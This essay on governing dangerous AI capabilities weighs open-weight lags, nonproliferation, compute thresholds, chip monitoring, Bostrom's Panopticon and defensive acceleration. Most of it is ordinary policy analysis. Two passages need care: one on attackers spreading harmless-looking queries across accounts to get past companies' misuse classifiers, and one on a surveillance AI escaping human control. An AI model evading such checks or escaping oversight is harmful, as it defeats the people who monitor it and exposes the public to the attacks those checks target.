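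Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after the developer has shown it can control the risks. The developer can reverse every stage before the last, so it can learn from mistakes while it can still withdraw the model. But a tiered system restrains only the developers that adopt it, and in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights.

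### How long a capability stays closed

Open models now trail closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months since January 2026.

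The gap seems wider for hacking. Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by comparing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. In August, AISI estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models trail by roughly 4–6 months where the test data are public but 8–10 months where they are private. These comparisons also start from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so a company that holds a model back can give the world more warning than the public gap suggests.

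### Nonproliferation, and the case for using the delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them from rogue actors, developers would secure their model weights against theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. These measures target terrorists and other malicious users. For great powers racing each other, the paper instead proposes deterrence, in which a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

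The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe. She objects to nonproliferation because the cost of the best model rises every year while the cost of matching any given model falls. A government can track who is close to the frontier by watching a few enormous data centers. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help make a particular pathogen or break into a power grid, and the number of people who can get such a model keeps growing.

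Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first guard a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil. Bostrom worries about a real version of this and advises against research on laser isotope separation, because methods that enrich uranium with less energy or in smaller plants make it easier to build a bomb. More efficient training likewise makes it easier to build advanced AI, but companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue it.

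Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In biology, preparing might mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed for a while. Bostrom also thinks a short delay can help, but warns that it doesn't solve the problem when protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

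Recent figures pose a problem for Toner's proposal. She described the lag as months or years, but on most measures it is now about three to seven months. That may be enough to find and patch many software flaws, but it is very little time to build vaccine factories or replace a power grid's control systems. Toner herself says the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together. But a shorter lag is also a problem for nonproliferation, since it means that capabilities are spreading sooner.

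Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want most of the effort devoted to resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They think nonproliferation is brittle because if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, a society that relied on restricting access has little else to protect it. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, works against a bioterrorist whether or not AI helped.

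That last point is right, but the same defenses may have to become much stronger. If AI multiplied the number of capable attackers by a hundred, defenders would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed just to keep the risk the same.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to control open weights, ordinary paid access and perhaps the publication of research. They fear that each failure would justify a further restriction. They cite encryption software as a precedent. The US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s but later gave up most of those limits, and encryption became the basis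 of online banking and commerce.

The encryption case shows that governments can overestimate the danger of a technology, but not that they are doing so now. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many small organizations to act, and that the US government has done little so far. They also concede in their 2025 essay that limiting access may be necessary if AI becomes a superintelligence, and that open release could then make it harder to control. Much of their case against nonproliferation depends on their forecast that AI will remain a "normal" technology.

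### Giving defenders access first

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use such a buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organizations through the project. The company warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe.

They did spread within about half a year. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, identifies GLM-5.3 as the open model that crossed the same threshold. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in kind. A wave of critical vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", then surfaced in widely used software. By the end of the month, Lambert still largely held this view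 but was "nervous" about it.

The lack of a catastrophe after GLM-5.3 came out is weaker evidence for Lambert's original claim than it looks. Defenders had been using Mythos and similar models to search for software flaws since April. If Mythos had been released openly that month, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet searched in this way. Nobody knows how much difference the defenders' searches made, because the surge in patches also had other causes.

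Finding a flaw first is not enough to protect users, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch before users receive it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users and work out which weaknesses they fixed. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A head start therefore helps most where organizations install updates quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and small agencies often lack the staff to do this.

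### The US government's attempts to control access

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

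The episode shows that a government can quickly take a closed model off the market if the company is within its jurisdiction. Anthropic could comply because customers used the models through services it controlled. The same order would have done little to stop people from using weights they had already downloaded, and the US has much less legal power over a Chinese developer. US policymakers also debated banning open models that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

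Capabilities can leak out of closed models too. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company can collect these without stealing the model's weights, by asking it a great many questions through accounts that look ordinary.

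How much distillation matters is disputed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers it the main reason the US lead has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. If the official is right, the size of the US lead depends partly on how freely American companies sell access to their models. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would then delay imitators as well as attackers. But a company that wants a mass market can't screen every customer closely, which makes distillation hard to prevent.

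### Governing AI through chips

Compute governance tries to regulate AI through computing power, the one ingredient that is still scarce. The mildest measure is a reporting threshold, which requires a developer to notify a regulator if it expects a training run to use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

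Export controls go further by limiting who can buy the chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, though export controls are only one reason for this difference. A shortage of chips probably limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve, yet the leading open model is Chinese and only about three months behind the frontier.

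Smugglers can evade export controls, so some proposals would build in a way to check where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Toner doubts that features like this would stop terrorists, who need few chips, but thinks the features could help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

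Such an agreement could cap the size of training runs, with inspectors checking that large data centers stay below the limit. This would address racing, the Type-2a vulnerability, better than any other measure here. It would do less about Type-1 dangers, for the reason Toner gives.

Better training methods reduce how much computing power each capability takes. If the amount falls g-fold every year, a 100-fold fall takes

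t = ln 100 / ln g

years. At g = 3 that is about 4.2 years, and at g = 10 it is 2 years. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when a regulator set a limit would then take only 10²⁴.

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14). At that rate, g is about 2.8 and a 100-fold fall would take about 4.4 years (range 2.8 to 7.8). Their data end in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning and distillation, so they may underestimate the rate of progress for current models.

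More recent examples suggest a faster fall. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 86 times fewer. This pair is a poor basis for calculating g, because the Grok figure is speculative, the companies train differently, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But Kimi K2.5 is below both the American and the European thresholds, so a regulator relying on those thresholds alone would have missed it.

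The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed the strictest version of compute governance. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

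That margin would shrink as training became more efficient. After about 5.7 years at g = 3, or 2.7 years at g = 10, 16 chips running for a year could produce the capability that first took 10²⁶ operations. MIRI therefore proposes to ban research that makes training more efficient, as well as large training runs. This closes the gap in principle, but governments would then have to control research as well as hardware. Inspectors can count chips and watch data centers, but a better training method may begin as an idea shared by a few researchers.

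In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a government ban on nuclear physics fails partly because some of the students and academics it shuts out work out the secret. Unlike that government, MIRI has the advantage of being able to explain openly why it wants its proposed ban. Enforcing the ban would still require finding out what researchers were working on, which means monitoring people as well as chips.

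## AI-run surveillance as a remedy, and the alternatives to it

Bostrom arrives at monitoring people by ruling out the other ways to stop a Type-1 attack. Secrecy and control of materials would fail in a case like easy nukes. The threat of punishment deters most criminals but would not deter the apocalyptic residual, even if police were certain to catch every attacker afterward. That leaves preventive policing, which stops people before they act.

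The policing would have to be almost perfect. In the earlier illustrative example, when 1 in 100 would-be attackers is capable, the expected number of successful attacks is 8. If police stopped 90% of those attacks, the expected number would fall to 0.8, but there would still be a 55% chance of at least one success. To get that chance below 1%, they would have to stop about 99.9%.

According to Bostrom, whether surveillance is a feasible remedy depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. Making a pathogen would take weeks or months, which gives the police time, but much of the work would look like ordinary biology. He nevertheless thought in 2019 that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilize a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

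### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates really intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

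The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would show what people typed and read. The system could catch someone using a private copy of an AI model to plan an attack, which limits on weights and chips cannot do.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That is still narrowly true, since monitoring about 8.3 billion people at that price would cost $1.16 trillion, and world GDP in 2026 is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. However, $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its actual cost. It allows 38 cents a day to record, transmit and analyze everything a person does and to pay the officers. The poorest countries, where output per person is only a few hundred dollars a year, would need someone else to pay.

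AI makes such a price conceivable because most of the watching no longer requires people. Amodei gives the example of recording every public conversation in the United States, which he thinks would probably be constitutional. Sorting through that many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe and interpret all of them.

A system like this would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch it on. But he also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, if governments would otherwise build a cruder one in a panic.

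Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, although people sometimes read the Panopticon as his policy proposal. He says that VWH provides one reason for more surveillance, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he leaves out most of the reasons against surveillance because they are well known. In practice he would start with narrower steps, such as background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of key materials. But his critics are right that he says a general ability to deal with Type-1 black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

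### False alarms and missed attackers

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack, the same one-in-a-million share as in the earlier example. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, it flags 8 million of them, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that once easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. If the system caught every plotter, even that ratio would put 800,000 innocent people in prison, and it would require a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

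The tags also run all the time, so the number of people wrongly flagged depends on the period the error rate covers. If 0.01% is a daily rate and the errors are independent, the system would wrongly flag about 3.6% of people, or roughly 290 million, at least once a year.

In the Panopticon, a human reviews each flag before anyone goes to prison, which helps a lot. If officers cleared 99% of the 8 million innocent people flagged and never cleared a plotter, only 80,000 innocent people would remain, ten for each plotter. At ten minutes per case, 170,000 officers could review all 8 million in a day.

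The assumption that officers never clear a plotter is doubtful. Someone growing a dangerous virus may have a good cover story, and an officer who sees a thousand innocent people for every guilty one will come to expect innocence. Nobody could properly measure the miss rate beforehand either, because there have been so few real attempts at mass destruction to train or test a system on. Lowering the threshold would catch more plotters but also flag more innocent people.

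### Whether surveillance would add to the danger

Surveillance could also create more attackers. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Stronger policing could start a vicious circle in which repression radicalizes more people and the larger threat seems to justify more repression.

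The size of this effect is unknown, since Ćirković relies on fiction and on general scholarship about totalitarianism. But a system that stops 90% of attacks leaves the world worse off only if it makes the number of would-be attackers more than ten times larger. For a system that stops 99.9%, the number would have to grow more than a thousandfold. The objection is therefore much stronger against a half-built system than against a finished one, and any government that set out to build the Panopticon would have a half-built system for years.

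Ćirković suggests two other measures. The first is deradicalization, which would help but probably not enough. In the example with 8 expected successes, halving the number of motivated people lowers the chance of at least one success from 99.97% to 98%. The second is a map of possible technologies, which would show where black balls are likely so that researchers could avoid them. The map would also help anyone looking for a black ball, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. Ćirković presents both measures as additions to Bostrom's remedies, and concedes that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

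Despotism is a more serious worry because it doesn't depend on an unmeasured effect. Amodei points out that autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and that many people will refuse to do some things. AI would remove this limit on autocrats. It could also read billions of conversations, list everyone who disagrees with the government, and find groups of opponents before they grow.

VWH only calls for suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, but the cameras used to find bomb-makers could also be used to find journalists' sources. If the system were worldwide, dissidents would have no country to flee to. Governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists ever have, so a surveillance system that led to a permanent world dictatorship might cause the devastation it was meant to prevent. The AI running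 the system would also be dangerous if it escaped human control, because it would already be watching everyone and directing the police.

Domestic surveillance also does little about states racing each other, the Type-2a problem. Bostrom thinks it might make arms agreements easier to verify, but could just as plausibly make conflict worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

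Watching other states is a separate task, and AI may make it harder. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between a state hiding a nuclear weapons program and the outsiders trying to detect it. Their index is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the ability to hide and D is the ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30, so detectors begin with the advantage. AI then makes P grow quickly along an S-shaped curve, because commercial companies keep improving general-purpose models. D rises in occasional steps, since governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. If P overtakes D, hiding becomes the better bet. Allison and Herzog chose these numbers to illustrate the contest and do not offer them as a forecast. AI also helps detectors, for instance by searching satellite images, but international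 agencies can take years to adopt new tools.

### Surveillance that is harder to abuse

Bostrom's answer to the danger of abuse is "structured transparency". The surveillance system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, designers could split the key that decrypts a recording between a court, an opposition party and a foreign inspector, so that none of them could open it alone. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

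Every safeguard against abuse can also delay a justified intervention. If five parties must all agree, and each independently has a 95% chance of approving a genuine alarm in time, there is only a 77% chance that all five will. A severe Type-1 vulnerability requires far greater reliability. Letting the police act first and ask permission later would solve this problem but remove most of the protection against abuse. A government that controls the hardware and the army could also change the rules.

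Nielsen asks whether surveillance could leave people at least as free as they are now. In his 2023 notes, he proposes aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance" instead of provably safe AI. Provably safe AI protects the world only if everyone who builds a superintelligence uses it, whereas surveillance is more naturally a monopoly and can stop people who ignore the rules from causing harm. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, since nobody can mathematically prove how an institution will behave.

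Nielsen is hopeful partly because most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and put the regime's interests first, so many obvious improvements remain untried. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know about people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these organizations operate under courts, elections and a free press, and a system able to watch everyone could weaken all three. Nielsen has not designed such a system, and he suspects that better ways to deal with VWH exist.

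### What AI companies already monitor

AI companies already carry out a much narrower kind of surveillance by monitoring the use of their own models. Amodei reports that since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and that these account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He adds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party and shut down state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks. Companies can also check who their users are before giving them access, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

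Mistakes do much less harm here than in the Panopticon. A false alarm leads to a refused answer or a closed account, so a company can accept an error rate that would be intolerable if false alarms sent people to prison. But an attacker can spread harmless-looking questions across several accounts or companies. Amodei notes that some companies have no such classifiers, and worries that others will drop theirs to save money.

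Companies can't monitor a model that someone runs privately, because they never see the prompts. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, so company monitoring covers a new capability well for less than a year. After that, governments would have to watch rented servers, private computers or the people using them.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and domestic surveillance

The government can also buy AI surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of its AI, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that he supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but that mass surveillance of Americans is "incompatible with democratic values". He argued that the law has not kept pace with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant,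 and AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military has "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026). *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that he asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful purposes" and said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing such surveillance.

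The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether mass surveillance is acceptable than about what the law already permits. If buying records and combining them with AI is legal, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule it out. These statements don't show that the Pentagon planned to do this. But Bostrom did foresee that societies might reach full surveillance because each step was convenient, without ever deciding to build a Panopticon.

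Fortune (2026) reported that the talks failed and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which Amodei says had never been done to an American company before. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that the agreement restricts "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but not of public information. Critics say that collecting public information can also amount to legal mass surveillance. One company's refusal offers little protection against surveillance if a competitor will accept looser terms.

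Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In August, a California judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

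### Defensive acceleration

The main alternative to surveillance is to make attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, especially ones that don't give a central authority more power. Nielsen notes that this overlaps with what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. A vaccine or a secure operating system works without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, so d/acc avoids the false alarms of surveillance and most of its risk of despotism.

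Defensive technology could do the most to close a Type-1 vulnerability in biology. Amodei lists early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better protective equipment, and air purification, including far-UVC (ultraviolet light that disinfects air). These defenses can shrink an outbreak without blocking every transmission. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, they must block more than two-thirds of transmissions, and if each would infect ten, more than 90%. That is demanding, but much easier than stopping 99.9% of attackers.

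Still, Amodei expects only limited protection for now. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to quickly organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Air-cleaning equipment that is running before an attack avoids the delay of organizing a response, but a great many buildings would need it, and it would do little against a disease that spreads through food or water. Mirror bacteria could be even harder to contain if they survived in the environment. Defense has better prospects in cybersecurity, at least for organizations that install fixes quickly.

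Defense is also hard to fund. Nielsen observes that safety is largely a public good, which markets undersupply because those who pay for it receive only part of the benefit. He thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem. He raises the possibility of taxing the harm that AI causes, similar to a carbon tax, but a catastrophe that has not happened is difficult to price.

Defenses help much less with the other vulnerabilities. Better vaccines would not stop companies or countries from racing to build superintelligence. Some defenses could make a Type-2a vulnerability worse, because a state that could shield itself from retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. Some weapons may have no adequate defense. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them, so if they ever became easy to make, governments would have to stop attackers before they struck.
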